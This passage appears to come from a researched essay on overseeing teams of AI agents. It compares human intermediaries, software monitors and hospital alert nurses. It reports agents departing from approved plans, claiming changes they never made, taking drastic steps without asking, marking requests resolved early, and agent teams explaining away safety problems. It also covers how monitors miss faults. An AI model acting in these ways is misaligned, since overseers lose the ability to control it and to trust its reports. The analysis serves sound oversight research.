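| Departing from instructions or plans | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | The agent reports a change it never made |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | The agent takes a drastic step without asking |
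| Poor conduct towards the user | 6.8% | The agent sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names and bookings |
| Gaming a measure of success | 1.9% | The agent marks support requests as resolved before customers confirm it |

Departures from instructions and misjudged authority together make up 42.5% of the failures. A person can recognise many of these only by knowing what the user asked for or would have allowed. An intermediary can read the written instructions, but not the ones the user assumed and never wrote down. By contrast, anyone watching can see that an agent has been repeating the same steps for an hour, and a timer could perhaps detect this too.

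The percentages are shares of complaints, mostly from people who write code, and they don't measure how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of complaints about a type of failure and the share of people in a later survey who had experienced it. Over the 18 months, departures from instructions and plans fell from about 31% of the reported failures to 21%, while problems with stopping and resources rose. If the change came from how agents behave rather than from what people choose to post, failures are shifting towards types that an outsider can recognise.

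In the survey, 73 experienced users read short scenarios and each rated five types of failure. They generally expected the types they considered most serious, such as an agent bypassing a security control, to be the hardest to notice. The correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61. People who had already experienced a type of failure rated it easier to notice than people who only thought it could happen. This suggests that users learn from the failures they meet, though the survey asked only how noticeable they thought a failure was and did not test whether they would notice it.

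One participant described learning from an incident in which an agent went beyond its task. They compared the files before and after, discarded all the changes and made the correction themselves. Since then they have read the changes before accepting them and no longer rely on the agent's summary.

### How overseers lose their skill

Users can also get worse at judging work they no longer do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is harder than running the process normally because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator has had little practice. Bainbridge added that the operators of early automated plants had learned to do the job by hand, but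 the next generation wouldn't have.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes an accident that fits this account. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 on its way from Brazil to France, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the wings lost lift. All 228 people on board died. Both junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated aircraft, where pilots watch the systems more than they fly. Loss of skill is one suggested cause, but the aircraft's design also contributed. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and the stall warning cut out at extreme angles, so it came back on whenever someone made the right correction.

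Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They describe approval fatigue, which sets in over a day of prompts, and a slower loss of the judgement that oversight requires, because people who delegate their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that better AI can make this worse, because reviewers have less first-hand knowledge of the work and are less likely to notice when the system is wrong.

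The evidence for this decline among people who oversee agents is still thin. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite is developers' accounts of their own experience and studies of people who used AI to write or solve problems. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This explains why adaptation would be difficult, but not how quickly skills fade or how many more faults get through.

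They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions, including approvals. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

A dedicated intermediary is at least as likely to lose skill as a user, because a salesperson who moves into full-time oversight may never make another sale, while one who uses agents still makes some. In the invented example of the 20-agent team, though, the intermediary could lose a lot of skill before the principal would do better without one.

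Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers should regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in the agents' work, giving overseers who miss them a break or retraining, and rotating people between tasks. Rotation has a drawback for an intermediary, because the gatekeepers in Katz and Tushman's laboratory were useful partly because they had known a project for a long time. Someone who oversees agents three days a week and does the underlying work on the other two might keep both their knowledge of the project and their skill at the task, but would have less time to examine the agents' output.

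### Blame without control

Srinivasan and Wei argue that an agent manager closes an accountability gap. Elish's work suggests that an organisation can close it harmfully, by making one person take the blame for faults they had little power to prevent. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human operator nearest to a failure in an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

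In Elish's example of the self-driving car, the human's job is close to an intermediary's. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put a safety driver at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. According to the preliminary federal report, the software failed to identify the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have braked in time, were off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking down before the crash and was partly to blame, but other people had decided how much would depend on her attention.

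Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Investigators had also had months to find the software error by the time the accidents became public.

An intermediary with access to every log is in a worse position than those technicians. After a failure, anybody can find the line that showed the fault and ask why the intermediary missed it, even if that day's logs had thousands of other lines. An intermediary who has time to examine only some of the agents' actions will miss many faults. An organisation could guard against unfair blame by recording which actions the intermediary agreed to examine and which the principal chose to leave unchecked.

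### Laws that rely on an overseer

The same problem can arise when a law requires a human overseer. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, but an agency can get around this by having someone approve the machine's decisions without checking them. Another 14 emphasise that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm, and seven ask for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

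Green objects that most research finds people unable to do what these policies expect of them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overruled algorithms that assess defendants, but typically made the decisions worse by detaining people whom the algorithm recommended for release. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were one exception, and overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green also objects that requiring oversight makes a faulty tool look safe and lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility to the official who uses it.

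This evidence only partly applies to agent teams. Many of the algorithms predict what a person will do, and nobody can check a prediction on the day it is made. An overseer can often spot an agent's mistake immediately by checking a file or a sender's address. Overseers who make these checks may therefore do better than judges and police officers.

Green proposes that governments justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then submit the justification to public review. A company could do something similar on a smaller scale by testing the proposed overseer with planted faults before its agents go live and showing the result to the principal.

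The European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when Green wrote, does set some conditions for overseers. *Article 26* applies to deployers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, credit and policing. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. They must also monitor the system, stop using it if they have reason to think it may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

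These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those that fall under product safety law, such as AI in medical devices. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a separate duty covering all staff who work with AI. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. The requirement for trained and competent overseers is unchanged in the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

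The EU AI Act doesn't require a dedicated intermediary. Deployers can organise their own staff, so a user with enough training and authority could do the job. The Act's conditions are close to those that Passi and Singh recommend. But Article 26 sets no minimum number of faults that the overseer must catch, so a deployer could comply and still lack the evidence that Green asks for. Most of the work that SaaStr gives its agents, such as newsletters and invoices, would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

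### What busy users miss

Supporters of a dedicated role can accept most of these criticisms and still doubt that users will do the checking. Users have other work, and their attention can fail. Reid and colleagues describe "oversight saturation", in which activity grows with the number of agents until people review it by reflex. This can go on for some time before a fault gets through and anyone notices, so a user with a clean record may simply have been lucky.

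Users also forget. Before showing any scenarios in their survey, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent had failed them, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 types, but once participants had read the scenarios, each type was familiar to at least one of them from experience. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but none had mentioned it unprompted. Forgetting does little harm if the user corrected the fault at the time, but it means the organisation can't learn much by asking users what went wrong last month.

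A user may also want the work finished too much to judge it fairly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee an agent if they benefit from having its output approved. Passi worked on both this recommendation and the laboratory study, so a leading critic of nominal overseers also gives a reason to separate the overseer from the user.

Users in different teams can't easily tell when their problems share a cause, either. Suppose an agent's database connection omits the last day of every month's data. The sales team finds a total slightly low, the finance team finds an invoice missing, and each corrects its own records by hand. Someone who saw both corrections could trace them to the same cause. None of these researchers has measured how often this happens. A shared list of faults might be enough to reveal the pattern. Users would have to fill it in and somebody would have to read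 it, but that is a few hours' work a week rather than a full-time post.

Overseers who are separate from the user tend to know less about the task the further they are from it. A second biologist who hadn't set the fly task would know how flies walk and would have no stake in finishing the task. Such experts are usually busy, so an intermediary could choose which work to send them, plant the test faults and keep the shared list, without having to judge the biology.

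## The case for monitoring and coordination by software

Software could choose which work goes to an expert, plant test faults and keep a list of known problems, since these tasks are mostly routine. It could also do most of the reading. A monitoring program can go through every action of every agent, equally thoroughly at any hour, for a small cost per agent. This avoids an intermediary's main weakness, which is that one person can examine only part of the work.

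### What full coverage is worth

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. It describes handing the check to classifiers, models that decide which proposed actions the agent may take.

Anthropic later made this automatic check the default and published a comparison with human review alongside a trial with 1,053 paid testers. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, reports that human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. These numbers favor the automated check, which Anthropic was announcing at the time, though the vendor argues that Anthropic had no commercial reason to make them look bad. The human reviewers were also users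 answering permission prompts, where approval fatigue is at its worst. A full-time intermediary would probably do better, but would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as these users did to match the software.

The comparison covers only dangerous commands. SaaStr's brunch invitation went out through an ordinary command, and a classifier could have stopped it only if someone had given the classifier the rule about which address to use.

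People also defer to agents on matters of judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so this is evidence of influence more than of error. Still, it makes human review a weaker standard for judging software than it first appears.

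Software is also cheap. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler without active human intervention. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, or about $10 a session. A monitor that only reads such sessions should usually cost less than the agents that produce them.

The invented 20-agent team shows how much monitoring every action could help. The team took 400 actions a day, 4 of them faulty, and with an intermediary the organisation corrected 18% of the faults. Suppose a monitor reads all 400 actions, flags half of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would raise about 22 flags a day, 2 of them for real faults. The principal, who had time to check 40 actions a day, could read every flag. If the principal recognises 80% of the faults, as before, they would correct 1.6 a day, or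 40%. This is more than twice the share corrected with the intermediary, and it adds no salary.

### Managers as relays

Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, argue in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* that AI can replace managers whose main job is to relay information.

Dorsey and Botha begin with the Roman army, which put eight soldiers under one leader, ten such groups under a centurion, and so on up to a legion of about 5,000. They say this was because one leader can manage only three to eight people effectively. A large organisation therefore needs many layers, and each layer slows information down. Dorsey and Botha trace this structure through the Prussian General Staff and the American railways to the modern firm. Spotify and others tried looser arrangements, but in their view large organisations return to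 hierarchy because nothing else has been able to route the information.

Block intends to use AI to route information. Its staff work remotely, so their decisions, code, plans and discussions are already recorded. From these records, AI would maintain a "company world model" that continuously tracks what people are building, what is stuck and where the resources are. A similar model of customers would draw on their payments, which Dorsey and Botha consider more reliable than surveys. An "intelligence layer" would then combine Block's services for each customer. For example, it might offer a restaurant a short-term loan before a seasonal dip in income, without a product manager having designed the offer.

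Three kinds of job would remain. Specialists build and run the system. "Directly responsible individuals" each own a problem, such as the loss of merchants in one segment, perhaps for 90 days, and have authority to draw on other teams. "Player-coaches" do technical work and help colleagues develop. Dorsey and Botha see no need for a permanent layer of middle managers, but they leave ethical decisions, novel situations and the highest-stakes choices to people.

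Their reasoning applies even better to agents than to Block's employees, because an agent's work consists of machine-readable records from the start. Software could take over the job of an intermediary who spent the day collecting and forwarding progress reports from 20 agents. In Jay Galbraith's terms, AI makes the information system a much stronger alternative to a linking role.

The argument is weaker on judging the work. When the intelligence layer can't put together what a customer needs, Dorsey and Botha treat the failure as a signal of what to build next. That signal doesn't reveal bad offers the system makes. If the restaurant's income had dipped because the owner was closing the business, the loan would be a mistake, but the system might record it as a success. In the detection chain, a world model improves reporting and makes more of the work available to examine, but somebody or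 something still has to recognise the fault.

The essay is also a plan, with no results yet. Dorsey and Botha say that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the new structure will probably break. Both have a stake in the plan's success. Botha is a member of Block's board, and Dorsey cut 40% of the workforce as part of the change, according to *Jack Dorsey*, Sequoia's page for a podcast interview.

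### Thirty thousand agents at once

Anthropic already runs more agents than any group of intermediaries could follow closely. In August 2026, about 30,000 were running at once on its main internal platform, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. SaaStr recommends spending 30 to 60 minutes a day managing every two or three agents. At that rate, 30,000 agents would take 5,000 to 15,000 hours a day, or the full working day of roughly 600 to 1,900 people. The comparison is rough, since SaaStr's agents have lasting jobs and many of Anthropic's may run only briefly, but no plausible correction would reduce the number to a handful of people.

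Anthropic combines checks before an agent acts with a review of the logs afterwards. Checking in advance can prevent something irreversible, but the check has to be quick and covers only the next action. The later review can cover a whole sequence of actions, even one in which each step looked harmless, though the damage may already be done.

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic measures this oversight because agents increasingly hand out dozens of tasks to other agents. The company wants to know if AI is moving from collaborating with people to making the more consequential decisions itself. Software does most of the checking, but Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators check how well it works. They would verify the company's safety practices and monitor the measurements from inside the company.

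### What one researcher did in the Fermat project

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete version that a computer can check, working for 11 days under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. The proof, which Anthropic published in September, contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step.

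Peng gave very little direction during the run. His only mathematical input was occasional notes about priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a theorem by Barry Mazur soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Peng's larger contribution came earlier, when he and colleagues at Columbia University built the platform Prove2Me. In the first attempts at the project, the agents lost track of the work and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind the platform, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent can split a hard statement into smaller ones, and any other agent can look up which pieces are ready for work. Prove2Me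 coordinated the agents as a manager would, and Peng's role was closer to that of an engineer who designs the system than an intermediary who watches it.

Lean did most of the checking. During the run, Prove2Me marked a theorem as proved when it followed from the statements directly beneath it, which did not guarantee that the whole tree was valid. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as one project, which would have failed if any step had been missing. One outside tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and another, an independently written version of Lean's core, accepted every part. To trust the result, a person needs to understand the one-line statement and trust the checkers, but does not need to read the 13 million lines.

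Lean cannot determine whether an unproved statement is true, so other agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone worked on it. These reviews caught several false statements but missed others. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned through one case instead of computing it. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample. At worst, such a mistake would probably have wasted effort, since Lean would have rejected any attempted proof.

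The checkers also didn't assess how useful the proof would be to other mathematicians. Claude listed the problems in its own assessment about two weeks later. Roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. One software update forced individual repairs to 19% of the files, and according to the project's documentation, nobody has refereed the proof as mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, however, considered such proofs robust enough to build on. If a team had wanted a readable library, someone would have had to ask for it.

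*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second Anthropic run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher steering them, even through occasional notes about priorities. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the first. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed every action afterwards.

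However, people had done part of the coordination in advance. They gave the agents a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 results from the earlier proof, and they appointed the lead agent. The task was also unusually well suited to software oversight, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Nothing comparable to Lean can certify that a letter to a sponsor suits the firm or that an analyst chose the right method. For such work, the monitor has to be another fallible model or a set of rules that covers only the problems people anticipated.

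### Organising the same model differently

Anthropic's first attempts failed, but later ones succeeded after a change in how the agents shared their work. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes systematically. It proposes a field called "Agent Management Science", which would investigate how to organise and oversee agents, starting with hypotheses from research on human organisations.

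The main test used a single model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a collection of research-level mathematics. Agents working independently solved 35% of the problems, a team of four solved 57%, and a team organised in phases solved 78%.

| Organisation of the agents | Share solved | Problems solved out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% | 8 |
| Team of four | 57% | 13 |
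| Phased organisation | 78% | 18 |

Collaborating agents tend to settle on the same idea too early. Lattimer and colleagues call this an "idea basin" and liken it to groupthink in human committees. Their phased organisation counters it by exploring alternative approaches and having a team check each promising answer.

Another test compared the same ten agents working as one group and as separate teams. The better structure improved results by up to 13 percentage points, but which one was better depended on the task. Lawrence and Lorsch found much the same about linking roles in human firms.

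The phased organisation improved on the team of four by only five problems out of 23, so luck could account for some of the difference. The improvement from 8 to 18 is harder to attribute to luck. Both tests measure performance more than oversight. They show how to get more right answers from a team, but not whether a principal would hear about the wrong ones, or whether the agents did anything the principal would have forbidden.

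The findings still matter to a firm considering hiring an intermediary. If its agents duplicate work or pursue a bad idea together, rearranging them may help more than adding a person to pass messages between them. Agents are also easier to experiment on than staff because, as Lattimer and colleagues point out, an organisation can return agents to an earlier state and replay the same work under a different arrangement.

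### When agents check agents

Teams of agents don't automatically make good use of their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four models hold a four-round discussion and then took a majority vote. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. At the larger shortfall, a team whose best member could solve 80 out of 100 problems alone would solve 47.

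Telling the teams who the expert was did not close the gap. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everybody else's, and larger teams did worse. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. But because the agents compromised, the team's results barely suffered when Pappu and colleagues instructed one agent to sabotage the work.

These teams had no assigned roles, so the results don't contradict Lattimer and colleagues, whose better designs imposed a structure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together efficiently when one can call on another like a tool, with a defined request and reply, but struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. For monitoring, this suggests that a single agent's warning should go straight to whoever can act on it, because a group of monitors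 that has to discuss it first may persuade each other to dismiss it.

Adding monitors doesn't help much if they all miss the same things. Lattimer and colleagues note that agents built on the same or similar models tend to make the same mistakes and to agree with what they are told even when it is wrong. If one monitor catches 89% of dangerous commands, adding a second of the same quality with unrelated errors would reduce the share missed from 11% to about 1%. If the second monitor missed the same commands as the first, the share would stay at 11%. The false lemma in the Fermat project suggests that similar agents can still catch each other's mistakes when they use different methods, since one argued and the other calculated. An ordinary test, a rule or a person may add more independence than another copy of the model.

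The most worrying evidence comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compares single agents with teams of nine (one project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same model. (This is Siddarth Srinivasan, not the Srinivasan who proposed agent managers.) In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

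The two goals were incompatible. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points less of the cases than the single agent's did. In a group with 28 cases, the teams' software would miss 16 or 17 more. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a different task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a firm can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even the team itself, on other work.

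Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own module, and agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished system was safe. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's responsibility. Neither peer review nor telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety reliably fixed this. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

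This finding supports one part of the case for an intermediary, because a dedicated role with real authority worked better than responsibility shared among everyone. But an agent held the role, so the finding equally supports using software for the middle layer. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the target, but a hospital's leaders might prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases. In a real hospital, an overseer could help most by telling the leaders that their goals conflict and asking which one should give way. An agent could do this too, if it had instructions on when to stop and ask.

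### Who reads the flags

Somebody still has to deal with what a monitor reports. In the invented example, the principal could read all 22 flags from a team of 20 agents. If the team grows to 200 agents and everything else grows in proportion, the monitor produces about 218 flags a day, of which 20 are real faults. A principal who has time for 40 flags and picks them at random will correct about 7% of all faults, slightly less than the 8% they corrected in the 20-agent team without a monitor.

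An intermediary who can read 200 items a day is now useful again. With the same rates of recognition, reporting and action as before, the organisation would correct about 16% of the faults. Better software could again make the intermediary unnecessary, by raising fewer false alarms or ranking the most serious flags first. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.5% of sound actions, the 200 agents would produce about 40 flags a day, and the principal could read them all.

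Whether software replaces the intermediary therefore depends a good deal on how many false alarms it raises, and on whether they grow faster than the time the principal has to check them. A small team with a decent monitor may not need an intermediary. In a large team, the intermediary's job shifts from reading the agents' work to sorting flags, adjusting the monitor and following up cases that depend on the firm's own rules. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees at Anthropic were already spending time on such "meta-work".

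Software can also take over some of the explaining. Minutes after the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, a member of the team asked in the chat whether the whole theorem was now formalised. An agent replied, much as a careful human intermediary would have, that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check", and explained what the check would cover.

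Faults that the monitor misses are harder to find automatically because they produce no flags. In the 20-agent team, a principal who has read the day's 22 flags has time to check 18 more actions. The 2 missed faults are among 378 unflagged actions, so random checks would find one about every 13 days. Planted faults would reveal the monitor's weak points much sooner, but inventing realistic ones takes someone who knows how the business can go wrong.

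## Whether the role improves results: hospitals and nuclear control rooms

Hospitals have years of experience in deciding who should read a monitor's alerts. Many use software that estimates from each patient's record how likely the patient is to become dangerously ill, and raises an alert when the risk is high. Some hospitals show the alert directly to the nurses and doctors treating the patient. Others send it to a nurse who works elsewhere and reads the record before calling the treating staff. If an intermediary improves results, the hospitals that use one should do better.

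The comparison only partly fits AI agents. These programs predict what will happen to a patient but take no action themselves, so nobody has to work out what an agent did or why. The closest equivalent is an agent team that produces more flags than the principal can read, where the flags can either go straight to users or go to an intermediary for review first.

### From the model to the nurse to the doctor

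Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using a system called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues describe how it works in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Every hour, a model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their medical history, vital signs, test results and medication. A separate program checks every five minutes whether anyone already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis. A nurse on the rapid response team, which deals with emergencies throughout the hospital, sees the results on a tablet, where patients who meet the criteria have black cards and those at high risk have red ones.

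The nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the emergency physician in charge. If the physician agrees that the patient probably has sepsis, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list and checks over the next six hours that staff complete every step the guidelines require. The nurse may not diagnose or treat sepsis independently. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and 7 more were at high risk. Duke limited high-risk alerts to four an hour for one nurse.

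Duke chose this route because direct alerts had failed there. An earlier warning system produced a pop-up more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) puts the share at 63%. The new model was better, but at the threshold Duke chose, only one in five high-risk alerts was correct.

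Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the introduction of Sepsis Watch and found that it disrupted how staff worked together. They call the effort to fix this "repair work". The rapid response nurses did most of it. Such work often goes unseen and undervalued, according to Data & Society, the institute that published the study.

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. The nurses avoided phoning just before a change of shift, and if several patients in one part of the department had alerts, they often covered them all in one call. They read the chart first so that they could mention, for instance, that the doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Nobody had planned this step, but the nurses added it because they expected questions from the doctors.

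Differences in rank required more tact. Royer (2020) points out in *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of Elish and Watkins's study, that Sepsis Watch reversed the usual hierarchy, since a nurse who had never seen the patient was now phoning a senior doctor about a possible diagnosis. Nurses asked how the doctor was, partly to judge the doctor's mood, and then kept the call short. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that they never argued with a doctor who wasn't worried about sepsis, because the doctor had seen the patient and the nurse had only seen a screen. Gatekeepers in Katz and Tushman's laboratory did something similar, as do intelligence officers in the Dutch police when they pass crime forecasts to patrols.

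The doctors agreed that a phone call got their attention when a pop-up didn't. But calls interrupted their work, and some gave them no new information. One doctor said a call came about an hour after every order for blood cultures. This is plausible, because the model's inputs include what doctors order, so a doctor who already suspects an infection can raise the patient's risk score by testing for it. Adding a nurse also used up part of the early warning, because some nurses waited for more results to appear in the chart before they felt confident enough to phone.

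Duke simplified the chain in two ways. At first, the rapid response nurse gave treatment reminders to a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass them on to the bedside nurse. Duke found that this didn't work well, so it had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. It also stopped requiring a call to the doctor when the doctor had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

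### What happened to Duke's patients

Duke has published little about the effect on patients. In the six months from March 2018, before the launch, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch* reports that compliance with the three-hour guidelines doubled during the six-month pilot, compared with the average for the previous two years. The doubling comes from federal quality data, which are based on a sample of charts and presumably showed a starting point lower than 51%, since doubling 51% would give more than 100%.

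Duke also registered a clinical trial comparing patients before and after the launch, which BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists as completed in July 2019 with 32,003 participants. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues wrote in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (January 2024) that nobody had yet reported whether Sepsis Watch improved patients' outcomes. Duke evidently still values the system, because Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* lists the expansion of a second version into Duke Regional Hospital.

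Even a clear fall in deaths would leave the nurses' contribution uncertain. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls helped mainly by reminding doctors about sepsis, regardless of which patients the app had flagged. One doctor described becoming more vigilant from expecting the phone to ring and imagining the nurses upstairs looking down. If reminders were the main cause, calls about randomly chosen patients would work nearly as well, and Duke could keep the nurses and stop using the model.

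### Nineteen hospitals in California

Kaiser Permanente, a healthcare company that runs its own hospitals, has better evidence. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor calculates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die there or need an unplanned move to intensive care. An alert goes off when the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8%, which happens about once a day for every 35 patients. Kaiser hides the scores from ward staff to prevent alert fatigue. Specially trained nurses monitor the scores remotely, and when there is an alert, they review the patient's chart and contact a rapid response nurse in the hospital. That nurse does a structured assessment and calls the patient's physician, who can begin a rescue protocol or arrange palliative care. The remote nurses then check that the hospital follows the procedure.

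*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) evaluated the program as Kaiser introduced it at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. The hospitals started at different times, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison. The researchers found comparable patients there by running the model on past records and selecting everyone who would have triggered an alert. They also included patients from the year before the first hospital started.

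Where the program was running, the patient died within 30 days of the alert in 15.8% of the 15,487 hospital stays with an alert. The figure was 20.4% for the 28,462 comparison stays (Kaiser Permanente, 2020). Part of that gap came from differences between the patients and from general trends over time. After adjusting for these, Escobar found the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

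Only the first three hospitals started in random order. Kaiser scheduled the other 16 by geography and the availability of setup teams. The analysis accounts for lasting differences between hospitals, but a hospital that was already improving before it started the program would still make the program look better than it was.

The model's alert threshold also limited the remote nurses, who reviewed only patients with alerts. At that threshold, the model flagged 49% of the patients who went on to deteriorate, so the nurses could review at most about half of these patients.

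### Alerts that go straight to the bedside

Deaths have also fallen where alerts go directly to the staff treating the patient. Boussina and colleagues studied the COMPOSER model in two emergency departments in San Diego. The model alerts the patient's own nurse, who decides whether to tell the doctor. In the five months after it was introduced, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. They estimated that 11.4% would have died without it, a relative reduction of 17%. However, the rate had been 10.3% before the model was introduced, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The reduction was significant at only one of the two sites.

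TREWS, another sepsis model, alerts doctors and other treating staff at five hospitals. Adams and colleagues (2022) found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if nobody did. This comparison may overstate the benefit of quick confirmation, because clinicians may be quicker to confirm cases that are easier to recognise and treat.

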